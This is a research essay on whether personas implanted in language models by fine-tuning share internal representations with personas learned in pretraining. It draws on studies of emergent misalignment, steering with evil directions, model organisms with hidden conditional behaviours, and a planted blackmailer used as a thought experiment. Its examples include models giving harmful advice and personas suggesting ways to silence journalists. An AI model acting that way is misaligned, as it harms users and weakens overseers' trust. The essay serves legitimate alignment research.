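Subtracting one role's representation from another's within the fine-tuned model cancels g, because both roles share it. For example, a researcher could implant a pirate character, subtract the fine-tuned model's representation of a janitor from its representation of the pirate, and compare the result with the same difference in the original model, which learned both roles in pretraining. This correction fails if the implanted character has leaked into the other roles, since the subtraction would then also remove part of the character.

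### Subtracting a control fine-tune

Another way to remove the side effects is to train a second model that should have the same ones but no planted character. Suppose the shift of the first model consists of a side effect of length 3 and, perpendicular to it, a character part of length 1 that points exactly along the right persona direction. The cosine with that direction is

1 / √(3² + 1²) = 1 / √10 ≈ 0.32

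If the control has exactly the same side effect, subtracting its shift leaves only the character part, and the cosine with the persona direction rises to 1. Without this subtraction, the persona direction accounts for only 10% of the shift's squared length, and a researcher might conclude that the character is mostly new.

Real controls don't match so well. If the two side effects have the same length but a cosine of c with each other, the squared length that remains after subtraction is

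2 × 3² × (1 − c)

For c = 0.9, this is 1.8. If the remainder is perpendicular to the character part, the cosine with the persona direction is 1 / √2.8, or about 0.60. For c = 0.5, the remainder is as long as the original side effect, so the cosine is 0.32 again. A control that resembles the planted model even less makes the estimate worse than using no control.

The control should therefore start from the same model as the implanted character and use the same training method. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with several training methods. The resulting shift had a cosine of 0.17 with a misaligned-persona direction when they trained a rank-1 adapter, and −0.10 when they updated all the weights. A fully fine-tuned control would therefore be of little use for a character implanted with LoRA.

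As controls, Drake and Eberstadt used secure code written for the same requests, and good medical advice to match the bad. They distinguished a large erosion of the model's alignment, which was not specific to emergent misalignment, from a nearly perpendicular movement along the persona direction, which was specific to it. The numerical example above has the same structure, but its lengths are invented.

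*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used a larger set of controls, 104 adapters trained with the same prompts, domain and format as their harmful counterparts but with harmless answers. On average, misaligned behaviour barely changed in the controls. The exception was one combination involving code, where training on code in general may explain part of the effect. A control's activations can shift a lot even when its behaviour doesn't change, as happened with the aligned model in the August analysis, so researchers need to measure both.

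### What each control rules out

The fine-tuning shift already involves one control, the original model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains that a comparison with an identical copy that missed the training shows that the training caused a change, but not which part of the training did. For a planted character, five more controls would help narrow this down.

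| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Neutral documents in the same format | The format, the writing style or the amount of training caused the result |
| The same documents with shuffled traits | The character's name and vocabulary caused it, without any coherent character |
| A second training seed | It was an accident of one training run |
| Dilution with web text | It came from a push that only narrow data allows |
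| The original model with the documents in its prompt | The content was enough to cause it, without any change to the weights |

Neutral documents are hard to write because they should not suggest a person of their own. For a planted Darwin, they might be profiles, letters and interviews about a harbour or a railway, written by the same model and from the same templates as the Darwin documents. *Finetuning spillover* describes an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names made it adopt a broader 19th-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds. Control documents in Victorian prose could therefore plant part of Darwin's character by accident, and subtracting the shift they cause would remove that part from the shift measured for Darwin.

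A researcher could shuffle the traits by keeping the character's name and setting but giving the character a different temperament in each document, drawn from a fixed list. Every trait word would appear as often as before, but the character would be cruel in one document and gentle in the next. If the shuffled version matched the natural villain as well as the unshuffled version did, the match would come from the vocabulary. The model might learn that the character is erratic, so it is worth asking the model to describe the character before using this control.

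Seeds can affect some measurements much more than others. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake-baking organisms on the same data in two other orders, readability hardly changed. But Wang, Engels and colleagues found that vectors trained for the same function from different seeds had low cosine similarity to one another, even though they produced the same behaviour. A low cosine similarity between a planted character and a natural persona is little evidence that they differ if two copies of the planted character are just as far apart. It should be compared with the similarity between copies, which takes at least two training runs to measure.

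Diluting the training data with web pages tests the effect of the constant push only if the diluted and undiluted models show the character equally strongly, so the diluted model may need longer training. If a mismatch with the natural persona disappears at equal strength, the narrow data probably caused it. If the mismatch remains, the format or writing style of the character's documents could still be the cause, because adding web pages changes neither.

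The last control separates the effect of reading about a character from the effect of training on it. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states in a model's context, which vanish in a new conversation, from states in its weights, which remain. The original model could read some of the documents, followed by the same test passages as the fine-tuned model. It would read only a sample because 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each come to 20 million tokens. If reading the sample moves the activations away from the natural persona as far as training does, and in the same direction, the content of the documents explains the mismatch, whereas if only training does so, the weight changes are responsible.

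Prompts have side effects too. Some of Szablewski and colleagues' prompted models showed their quirk in up to 12.5% of answers to unrelated questions, while the trained models averaged 0.14%. The prompted model therefore needs its own control, with neutral documents of the same length in the prompt.

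## Testing shared machinery by steering and by transfer of behaviour

Two vectors can point in similar directions in a model's activations but affect its behaviour differently. The direction for an implanted villain might have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction for a villain learned in pretraining, yet the villainous behaviour could come from the 64% of the implanted direction's squared length that the pretrained direction doesn't account for. To find out which part matters, researchers change the activations and measure how the behaviour changes. They can also leave the activations alone and infer similarity from how readily a behaviour learned from one character spreads to another.

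### Adding and removing a direction

Let s be the implanted character's direction, usually the fine-tuning shift, and v the direction of a similar persona in the original model. Researchers add a direction by steering. To remove one, they subtract the part of each activation that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Two models and two directions give four useful tests.

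| Test | If the characters share machinery | If they have separate machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Add s to the original model | It starts to act like the implanted character | It barely changes, or becomes incoherent |
| Add v to the fine-tuned model | The implanted character becomes more pronounced | The natural persona appears in its place |
| Remove v from the fine-tuned model | The implanted character weakens | The implanted character survives |
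| Remove s from the original model while it plays the natural persona | The natural persona weakens | The natural persona survives |

Removing a direction can settle questions that a cosine leaves open. Suppose s has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with v. Removing the part of s along v shortens s only to about 9.5. With the same cosine, the character's behaviour should hardly change if it depends on the whole of s, but should disappear if it depends only on the part along v.

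Adding s to the original model is an easier test to pass, because traces of the training topic in s could produce some Darwin-like text without a persona. The researcher should therefore look for traits that vocabulary can't explain, such as how the steered model responds to criticism.

All four tests need an unrelated character for comparison, in addition to the usual random directions and coherence checks. If removing v also stops the model from playing a cheerful janitor, then the model needs v for role-play in general.

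Nobody seems to have published results from all four tests on an implanted character. Most of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, where the "character" is little more than a tendency to give harmful answers.

### Using one fine-tune's direction on another

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested whether removing a direction found in one misaligned model also reduces misalignment in others. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each. According to Nadaf, the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer cut that model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data with other adapter settings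 reduced their misalignment by 90% and 78%.

Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets therefore used much the same machinery, at least when they were copies of a single model. This does not show that the machinery existed before fine-tuning, because the direction came from a model that was already misaligned. Soligo and colleagues only hypothesise that the direction had a role at that stage.

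Their work also suggests that comparing two vectors by cosine at a single layer can miss a connection between them. One model had the smallest possible adapter, which writes along a single vector. That vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, yet the adapter caused misalignment, apparently because later layers converted its vector into the misalignment direction.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the convergence depends on the format of the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. When the researchers rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.46 in a Qwen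 model.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. They list no random direction for comparison, so general disruption may explain part of the increase, but removing the insecure-code direction clearly didn't have the same effect as removing the medical one.

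A planted character could show the same dependence on format. A villain might have one direction after training on interviews and another after training on chat logs, and removing one might leave the other intact. A researcher would need to plant the character in both formats to tell whether a failed transfer comes from the character or the format.

### Directions from before and after fine-tuning

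Nadaf came closest to a two-way test of a direction found before fine-tuning. He extracted the recklessness directions from the original Qwen model before training any misaligned version, and did not change them afterwards. When he added them to the original model at increasing strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

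Removing the directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But when Nadaf removed them from a model that had finished training, misalignment fell by only 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, or removal during generation may be a weaker intervention.

Nadaf never tested whether a model trained without these directions could still play a bad character on request. The directions might therefore be very general shared machinery that the model needs to represent any bad character. He did rule out the possibility that removing them works by disrupting the default Assistant. The directions overlap with the Assistant's direction, but removing only the part that doesn't overlap gave the same result.

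He also tried blocking the same directions in the weight updates instead of the activations. This barely changed the share of misaligned answers, from 26.7% to 26.6%. Like the 0.04 cosine, this result means that training can move a model's activations along a direction without changing the weights along that direction.

A direction from a fine-tuned model can also work in the original. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (July 2026), Zeng, Emami and Choi could not extract an evil direction from gpt-oss-20b with the usual method. The method needs examples of evil answers, and the model refused to write any when its system prompt contained the word "evil". They instead used a public fine-tune of the same model that puts completing the task ahead of honesty and consent. Its evil answers scored an average of 56 out of 100 for evil, compared with 4 for its contrasting answers.

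With the resulting vector added, the unmodified model gave answers with an average evil score of up to 62. The standard deviation was 44, close to the largest possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very evil or hardly evil. In some refusals, the model started reasoning towards a harmful answer, then identified the harm and returned to its safety policy.

The original model could apparently act on a direction that researchers could not extract from it. Failing to find a natural counterpart for an implanted character is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since the model may just be refusing to display it. However, the experiment did not compare the direction with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. Zeng and colleagues don't claim to have found a unique direction for evil. Fine-tuning could also have combined existing components in a way the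 original model never does on its own.

Drake and Eberstadt moved a direction between two Qwen models that share only their pretraining. The receiving model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This small effect is some evidence that pretraining supplies the machinery that acts on the direction. In another model, removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

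They got a very different result when they intervened during training. Steering a model away from the misalignment direction while it learned from bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers afterwards from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions did not raise it. The training probably compensated for the steering, leaving the model further along the misalignment direction once the steering stopped. Interventions during training change what the model learns, so comparisons between two existing characters are easier to interpret when the tests are run on the finished model.

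### Shared components

Different parts of the network could produce the same direction in two models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible, which are components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each of 368 heads, they copied the head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction.

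Three heads were among the top five for all three models. If each model's five heads were drawn at random from the 368, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, but even if they were drawn at random from the 96 heads in those layers, the expected number would be about 0.014.

Next, they replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output as it wrote its answers.

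| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir inserted the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. The inserted outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own outputs had. These tests used only nine prompts, and all the answers came from the medical model.

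A researcher could use the same method to find which heads matter when a fine-tuned model plays a planted villain, and which matter when the original model is asked to play a villain from pretraining. If the same heads mattered in both cases and their outputs were interchangeable, that would be much stronger evidence of shared machinery than high cosine similarity. Haseeb and Tahir compared fine-tuned models only with one another, so their results don't show whether the original model uses these heads to play a villain from pretraining.

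### The depth of the trained layers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that where training takes place in the network affects how far a trait spreads. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

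Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the trait carries over. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, a single line for each pair of subjects fitted all five models well. Changing the learning rate or the adapter's rank mostly moved a model along the line.

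Training only three consecutive layers changed the slope, β. For medicine and home repairs, training the bottom three layers gave a β of 0.63, and training the top three gave 0.37. Suppose the rate of unsafe medical advice rises from 50% to 84%, and the rate for home repairs starts at 16%. The home-repair rate would then rise to about 36% with the bottom layers and 26% with the top ones. The slope was lower for the top layers in all ten pairs of subjects. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers were trained.

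Steering did not reproduce this pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues took the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations on unsafe and safe answers and added it to the original model, one layer at a time. Steering had the most effect in the middle layers. The slope showed no consistent trend with depth, though the estimates were noisy wherever steering produced few unsafe answers.

This may be because steering adds the trait to every answer, whereas a fine-tuned model expresses it only in response to certain prompts. Fine-tuning early layers may tie the trait to broad features of a prompt, and fine-tuning late layers to narrower ones. If so, two copies of a planted character could pass the same steering tests and still appear in different situations. Researchers comparing planting methods should train the same layers each time, or part of the difference between the characters will come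 from which layers were trained.

### Bees, otters and universities

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) studied similarity without looking inside the model. The quirk that the Assistant picks up, bee or crow, shows which character influenced it more.

The Assistant tends to adopt the quirks of characters who resemble it, which the researchers call the affinity effect. It appeared in all five pairs of characters they tried. They swapped the quirks between characters and averaged the results, in case one quirk was easier to learn than the other. The effect was smallest when both characters were polite and differed only in their role. In that case, the Assistant adopted the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the quirk of the character asking for help about 20% of the time. The effect also appeared in a base model fine-tuned on the stories, so it doesn't depend on the usual post-training.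 When the researchers used system prompts to make the Assistant increasingly similar to a sarcastic character, it generally adopted that character's quirk more often.

The Assistant obviously resembles helpful characters. The researchers then used the effect to test something less obvious, whether it more closely resembles characters from elite or less selective universities. They wrote stories in which a helper owns a university mug or sweatshirt, and filled in the university's name last so that the two sets of stories were otherwise alike. Helpers from universities such as Stanford and MIT had one quirk, such as comparing things to otters when someone was confused, and helpers from less selective universities had another. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' quirk 49.6% of the time and the others' 21.7%.

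Beliefs spread in a similar way. In another set of stories, characters argued for prioritising either future generations or people alive today. On open-ended questions, the Assistant favoured future generations 55% of the time if the elite characters had done so, 21% if the elite characters had favoured people alive today, and 28% if the researchers had assigned universities at random. A test with charities gave less clear evidence, because GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused charity 16% of the time before training and 69% after training with random universities. Most of that change therefore didn't depend on which characters went to Yale.

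The researchers conclude that the model represents the Assistant as more similar to people from elite universities. But they infer this similarity only from the transfer of quirks, without comparing activations. They define it as whatever makes a quirk carry over, so the transfer isn't independent evidence for it. Quirks might instead transfer because the model defers to prestigious sources. The researchers doubt this, because Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility had little effect on which implanted facts a model believed. The Assistant could also resemble these characters only incidentally, because it is an expert on many technical subjects.

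Besides the arbitrariness of the quirks, the researchers give another reason why their results may conflict with the persona selection model: a third-person story about a human is not direct evidence of what kind of character the Assistant is. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not have significantly more influence than stories about humans. This fits poorly with a theory in which training data matters because it is evidence about the Assistant. Its defenders could reply that a helpful human is evidence about helpful characters in general.

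The method could test a planted character directly. After planting a scheming adviser, a researcher could train the model on stories in which Iago has one quirk and Atticus Finch another, without mentioning the adviser. If the adviser picked up Iago's quirk, the model would be treating the two as similar. A model trained on the stories but not on the adviser would serve as a control, showing which quirk any villain would pick up. The stories would need to make up a fairly large share of the training data, because mixing in ordinary pretraining text made the effect in the base model much weaker.

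### Four ways to make Voldemort

Berczi, Kim and colleagues released Personascope, a set of behavioural tests for personas, in June 2026. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort in four ways: a two-sentence system prompt, examples in the prompt, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning that ties the character to a tag. All four versions gave nearly the same answer when asked who they were.

The four versions of Voldemort gave different answers when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists. The one made with examples refused to answer. The one tied to a tag recommended restrictive media laws, the ordinary fine-tune suggested finding compromising material, and the one made with a system prompt advised turning the public against the journalists, in a grand style that fit the character.

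Personascope has 30 test items and two main scores, one for how firmly the model keeps the persona's identity and one for how far its behaviour shifts towards harm. The system prompt did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, but ordinary fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of harm. Personas without harmful values are hard to assess this way. A model playing Marie Curie adopted the identity deeply but scored near zero for changed behaviour. Five of the six components of that behaviour score concern refusals and alignment, so the score would miss most of the ways Curie differs from an assistant.

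The samples were small, with 32 per measure for the four Voldemorts and only eight for most other combinations of model and persona. The error bars leave out variation between training runs. GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the model under test, though the main findings held when Berczi and colleagues used a second judge. The results also depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The fine-tuned Voldemort explained away its knowledge of modern technology in 94% of answers to leading questions and 55% of answers to the open versions, which are the ones used for the headline scores.

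### What behaviour can establish

Models can produce the same behaviour through different internal processes. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* compared how a model's activations shift when it is given examples in the prompt and when it is trained with LoRA on the same traits and tasks. The parts of each shift common to all inputs were nearly perpendicular, although the overall shifts became more alike in later layers. Two versions of a character such as Voldemort could therefore answer every question identically and still differ internally, especially in the earlier layers.

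Differences in behaviour are no easier to interpret. The Voldemort version of GPT-4.1 that refused to discuss journalists may have had a weaker persona, or it may have had the same persona but been overridden by safety training. The steered gpt-oss-20b sometimes began to reason towards harm and then refused, so a model can refuse even while an evil direction is active.

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from behaviour than it supports. They found that emergently misaligned models were more evil on prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and evil. For models with an evil system prompt, the average was −0.08, with values from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. They take this as evidence against the idea that misaligned models have acquired a general evil persona. The result is good evidence that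 the two kinds of model behave differently, but distance from the training data might affect how strongly a prompt evokes a persona and not which one it evokes. An evil persona that appears only on medical questions and one that appears on all prompts would produce different correlations even if the same direction inside the model represented both.

Behavioural tests are better at ruling out explanations. In one of the *Story Imprinting* experiments, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work. After training on these stories, the Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 66% after training on stories where the body language suggested enjoyment. It also became less keen on logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned. Copying phrases can't explain this, so the model must have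 inferred a preference and connected it to the Assistant. The experiment doesn't show whether the model represents that preference along the same direction for the Assistant and the characters.

Researchers can use a result like this to choose which activations to compare. The university stories suit this comparison because they differ only in a name. One could record the original model's activations as the helper speaks, subtract the average for the less selective universities from the average for the elite ones, and check whether the difference points towards the Assistant. Steering along that difference during training on the stories would then test whether it controls which quirk the Assistant adopts.

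## What a match or a mismatch says about external validity

Suppose researchers plant a blackmailer in a model and find that removing one direction from the activations stops the character from threatening people. They would like to know whether this would also work on a villain that the model learned from novels and news reports. A match between the two characters' representations seems to support that conclusion, but the argument has several steps:

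1. The two characters match on some measure, such as the cosine between their directions.
2. They match because the model uses the same machinery for both.
3. The finding depends on that machinery.
4. No other difference between the characters affects the finding.
5. The finding therefore holds for the natural villain.

The finding may depend on something other than the shared representations. Suppose the researchers had instead found that the blackmailer disappears when the prompt changes his name. That finding concerns binding, meaning how the model ties the character to his name. A shared direction for cruelty is no evidence that a villain learned in pretraining would disappear as easily.

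Other differences may matter only under conditions that nobody tested. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face in one of three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups had the same fear response to the visible face. When the face appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer responded. Likewise, a character learned from descriptions might match one learned from dialogue when the prompts are ordinary but differ from it when they are unusual.

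The uncertainty also accumulates across the steps. If the probability is 0.9 for shared machinery and 0.8 for each of the next two steps, the whole argument holds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58. If the argument fails, the finding could still be true of the natural villain for some other reason, but the match would not be evidence for it.

### Why a match can be cheap

Researchers have to describe an invented character in words the model has already learned. If the documents call the blackmailer cruel, patient and vain, the model will probably use its existing directions for those traits whenever it reads or writes about him. Those directions would match a natural villain's even if fine-tuning had built new structure for everything else about him, including the link between his name and his traits. Some overlap also occurs with any character. For example, Danilov and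 colleagues found the same core of Assistant features in a robot and a dog.

Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. Say the researchers start at even odds between shared and separate machinery. With shared machinery, a match has a probability of 0.9. With separate machinery it still has a probability of 0.6, because familiar traits tend to match anyway. Then

P(shared | match) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

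The match raises the probability of shared machinery only from 0.5 to 0.6. By the same calculation, a match on a test that separate machinery would pass only one time in ten would raise it to 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9.

A mismatch on the easy test is more informative than a match. A mismatch has a probability of 0.1 if the machinery is shared and 0.4 if it is separate, so observing one lowers the probability of shared machinery from 0.5 to 0.2.

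Running more easy tests adds limited evidence. Each match multiplies the odds by 1.5, so it would take six independent matches to raise the probability above 0.9. But matches on cruelty, malice and coldness are not independent, since a description in ordinary words would produce all of them.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a question in psychology that easy tests left open for a long time. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the results of decades of shock experiments. Amat and colleagues separated them by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could control the shocks. The rats later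 became passive, as only the second theory predicted. A comparable test for planted characters would insert the planted villain's activations into the original model, which should be able to use them only if the machinery is shared.

### What can cause a mismatch

A mismatch can occur even when the machinery is shared, because side effects of training can hide a true match. On the stricter test, a mismatch would normally lower the probability of shared machinery from 0.5 to 0.1. If side effects hide half of the true matches, a mismatch lowers it only to 0.38. How much of a finding still holds depends on what caused the mismatch.

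| Cause of the mismatch | Sign of this cause | Findings that remain usable |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of narrow training | A control fine-tune with neutral documents moves the activations in the same way | How the character behaves, but not how easily a tool detects it |
| Too few documents | The match improves as researchers add documents | That an effect exists, but not its size |
| Late planting | The same documents produce a match when they are spread through pretraining | Findings about characters that someone adds to a finished model |
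| Implausible content | The match worsens as the traits become less probable | Findings about the more plausible characters |
| A poor reference direction | Natural versions of the persona are just as far from one another | All of them, since the comparison was at fault |

Planting a behavior late in training may change the size of an effect but not its direction. For example, researchers used password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to estimate how many training examples it takes to recover a hidden ability. In a reply to Cloud and Slocum's *Narrow finetuning is different*, one of those researchers described a toy comparison in which a lock acquired in fine-tuning was more fragile than one present from the start. The researcher's best guess was that the original estimates were too low by a factor of 2 to 10, not more than 100. The finding that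 a few examples can recover the ability might therefore still hold, although the estimated number would be wrong.

Implausible content can make a character unstable. Slocum and colleagues implanted an inverse cube law of gravity in a model, which used the law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. An implanted poisoner who never lies might be just as inconsistent, matching his description in a story but not when the model reflects on him. A comparison made in only one of those settings would be misleading.

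A poor reference is probably the most common cause of a mismatch and the easiest to overlook. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that different ways of eliciting a trait bring out different facets of it, so a planted villain could match one natural direction for evil but not another. If none of the five causes explains the mismatch, the planted character probably relies on separate mechanisms, and findings about its internals should then apply only to planted characters.

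### Validity belongs to a claim

Biologists have long had this problem with animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that philosophers increasingly ask how model organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. The blog post *on model organisms 1* (2026) points out that some mouse strains develop diseases that look like human ones, but it is often unclear whether they have the same disease or only similar symptoms. For example, mouse cancers typically occur in young, healthy animals, while human cancers often occur in old people with weak immune systems. A drug trial in such mice may therefore be misleading even if their tumours look like human ones.

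A planted character can likewise be a good guide for one purpose and a bad guide for another. Compare two claims that researchers might make after studying planted villains:

- A probe trained on planted villains will detect villain personas that nobody planted.
- A filter that reads the model's answers, and that catches planted villains' threats, will also catch threats from villain personas that nobody planted.

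The claim about the probe requires the implanted and natural villains to have matching representations. If the natural villain used a different direction, the probe would miss it even if its threats were exactly the same. The claim about the filter requires only matching behaviour, because the filter doesn't use activations. The filter would still work if the two villains shared no internal mechanisms, provided that they threatened people in similar words.

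Schulz and Scheuber use criteria from animal research that fit this distinction. Face validity means that the animal's behaviour resembles the human condition, predictive validity means that the animal responds to the treatments that work in people, and construct validity means that the same explanation applies to both. The filter needs only face validity, while the probe needs something closer to construct validity. A claim that some kind of retraining removes villains would need predictive validity, and the most direct evidence would come from trying the retraining on a few natural villains.

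Some claims do not depend on whether the internal representations match. In one experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The trained Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and never when the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. This shows that a small number of stories about people can give an assistant a hidden, conditional behaviour. Comparing activations would not settle whether the novels in a pretraining corpus do the same. That would take an experiment with similar stories at the scale of pretraining.

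A match in behaviour supports a claim only if it is a match in the behaviour that the claim is about. When challenged, the historical figures that Sturgeon and colleagues created defended their mistaken beliefs 14% of the time after fine-tuning on questions and answers, compared with 62% after the constitution method. A researcher testing whether personas give up false beliefs under pressure would have reached opposite conclusions with the two methods.

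### Disagreements about realism

Marks and colleagues give the best reason to expect planted characters to be realistic. Pretraining gives a model flexible machinery for simulating people with different goals and beliefs. Adapting that machinery to fit new data is simpler than building something from scratch, so training should favour it. They make this argument about the Assistant, but it should apply even better to documents about an invented person, which resemble pretraining text more closely than chat transcripts do. However, they also cite small models that seem to have learned new abilities from scratch when fine-tuned on chess puzzles. They expect that much more post-training could also make models less like their pretrained versions, but this is a minor worry here because planting a character takes little training.

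*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* is compatible with all of this, but it argues that narrow training also leaves traces of its topic, which natural personas lack. Models fine-tuned on a broader specialist subject had weaker traces that were still partly readable, so fine-tuned models vary in how realistic they are. Szablewski and colleagues strengthened the case by building a quirk into the preference data from OLMo's normal post-training. The resulting models were often harder to read than ones that acquired the quirk afterwards, although they showed it about equally often. A tool that easily finds a planted character may therefore do much worse on a natural one.

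Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the realism of an implanted character also depends on its plausibility, since the same training method succeeded with some facts and failed with others. A stereotypical blackmailer might therefore be a reasonable proxy for villain personas learned in pretraining, even if an honest, generous poisoner is not.

The three positions address different questions, and all of them could be right about the same character. The argument for reuse matters most for claims about how a character thinks and acts, and the evidence on traces matters most for claims about detecting it. Plausibility matters for both kinds of claim.

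Cloud and Slocum raise several points against their own warning about narrow fine-tuning. A good theory of a phenomenon can justify extending a result to other kinds of training. Some real systems undergo narrow fine-tuning, including those customers make through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. And a future model that schemes might have the same faults as today's model organisms, with a tendency that is both fragile and oddly prominent. One reader objected that all training except pretraining is narrow, and another replied that researchers' training is narrower still.

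Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* distinguishes how realistic the training is from how realistic the resulting behaviour is. The team tested existing model organisms, including the characters that Maiya and colleagues trained from constitutions, and most had less consistent preferences than the models they came from. The worst failures were in AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods. Some of these were trained on synthetic documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 completions from the Qwen versions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt.

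Commenters rebutted some of the criticism. An AuditBench developer explained that the team had trained these models without reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment also reported. Another commenter argued that we should expect a model trained to be poetic or funny to be worse at following precise instructions. They accepted that the quirks were too prominent for auditing tests, but saw no problem for research on emergent misalignment or extreme character training. That seems right for most behavioural claims, but it is less convincing for a comparison of activations, because a character that appears in unrelated text will distort the fine-tuning shift.

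Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, suggests a way to gain confidence without measuring realism directly. If researchers build the same kind of model in several independent ways and a behaviour appears in all of them, a real system is more likely to show it too. For characters, researchers could implant the same blackmailer through documents, through a constitution and during pretraining. A finding that held for all three models would be fairly convincing even if their activations differed. But the methods would not be fully independent, because a language model usually writes the training text for all three, and patterns in its writing could produce the same false result each time.

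### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have planted a character through documents and compared its representation with that of a matched character from pretraining. The closest experiment is in Park's *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The models received only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. After training on seven kinds of question, a model had an internal map of the world that a linear probe could read.

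Park then added Atlantis, a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, by fine-tuning the model on questions that included them, mixed with the original data. To test whether the model had added the new cities to the same map, Park used a probe trained on 4,000 other cities. The probe located the invented cities fairly well when the fine-tuning questions did not involve distances, but its errors were nearly ten times as large when the questions did. In a model that had Atlantis in its training data from the start, the probe located the invented cities as well as any others, so the larger errors were not due to the cities being invented or being in the ocean.

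A model that learned about Atlantis only through distance questions answered those questions correctly but could not use Atlantis in other tasks. It represented Atlantis separately from the map, and mixing in the original data did not prevent this. The result may not carry over to characters, since they have no coordinates and these models are tiny. If it does, the kind of document could matter as much as the timing, and a model that learned about a character only through interviews might not be able to use that knowledge in other contexts.

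### A study that would fill the gap

The study needs a model whose entire training text is searchable, so that researchers can check what that text contains about each character. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) demonstrates the method with Pythia, a family of models trained only on a public corpus called The Pile. The paper uses a search tool called infini-gram to count names in that corpus. Depending on the category, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented name between 0 and 2 times.

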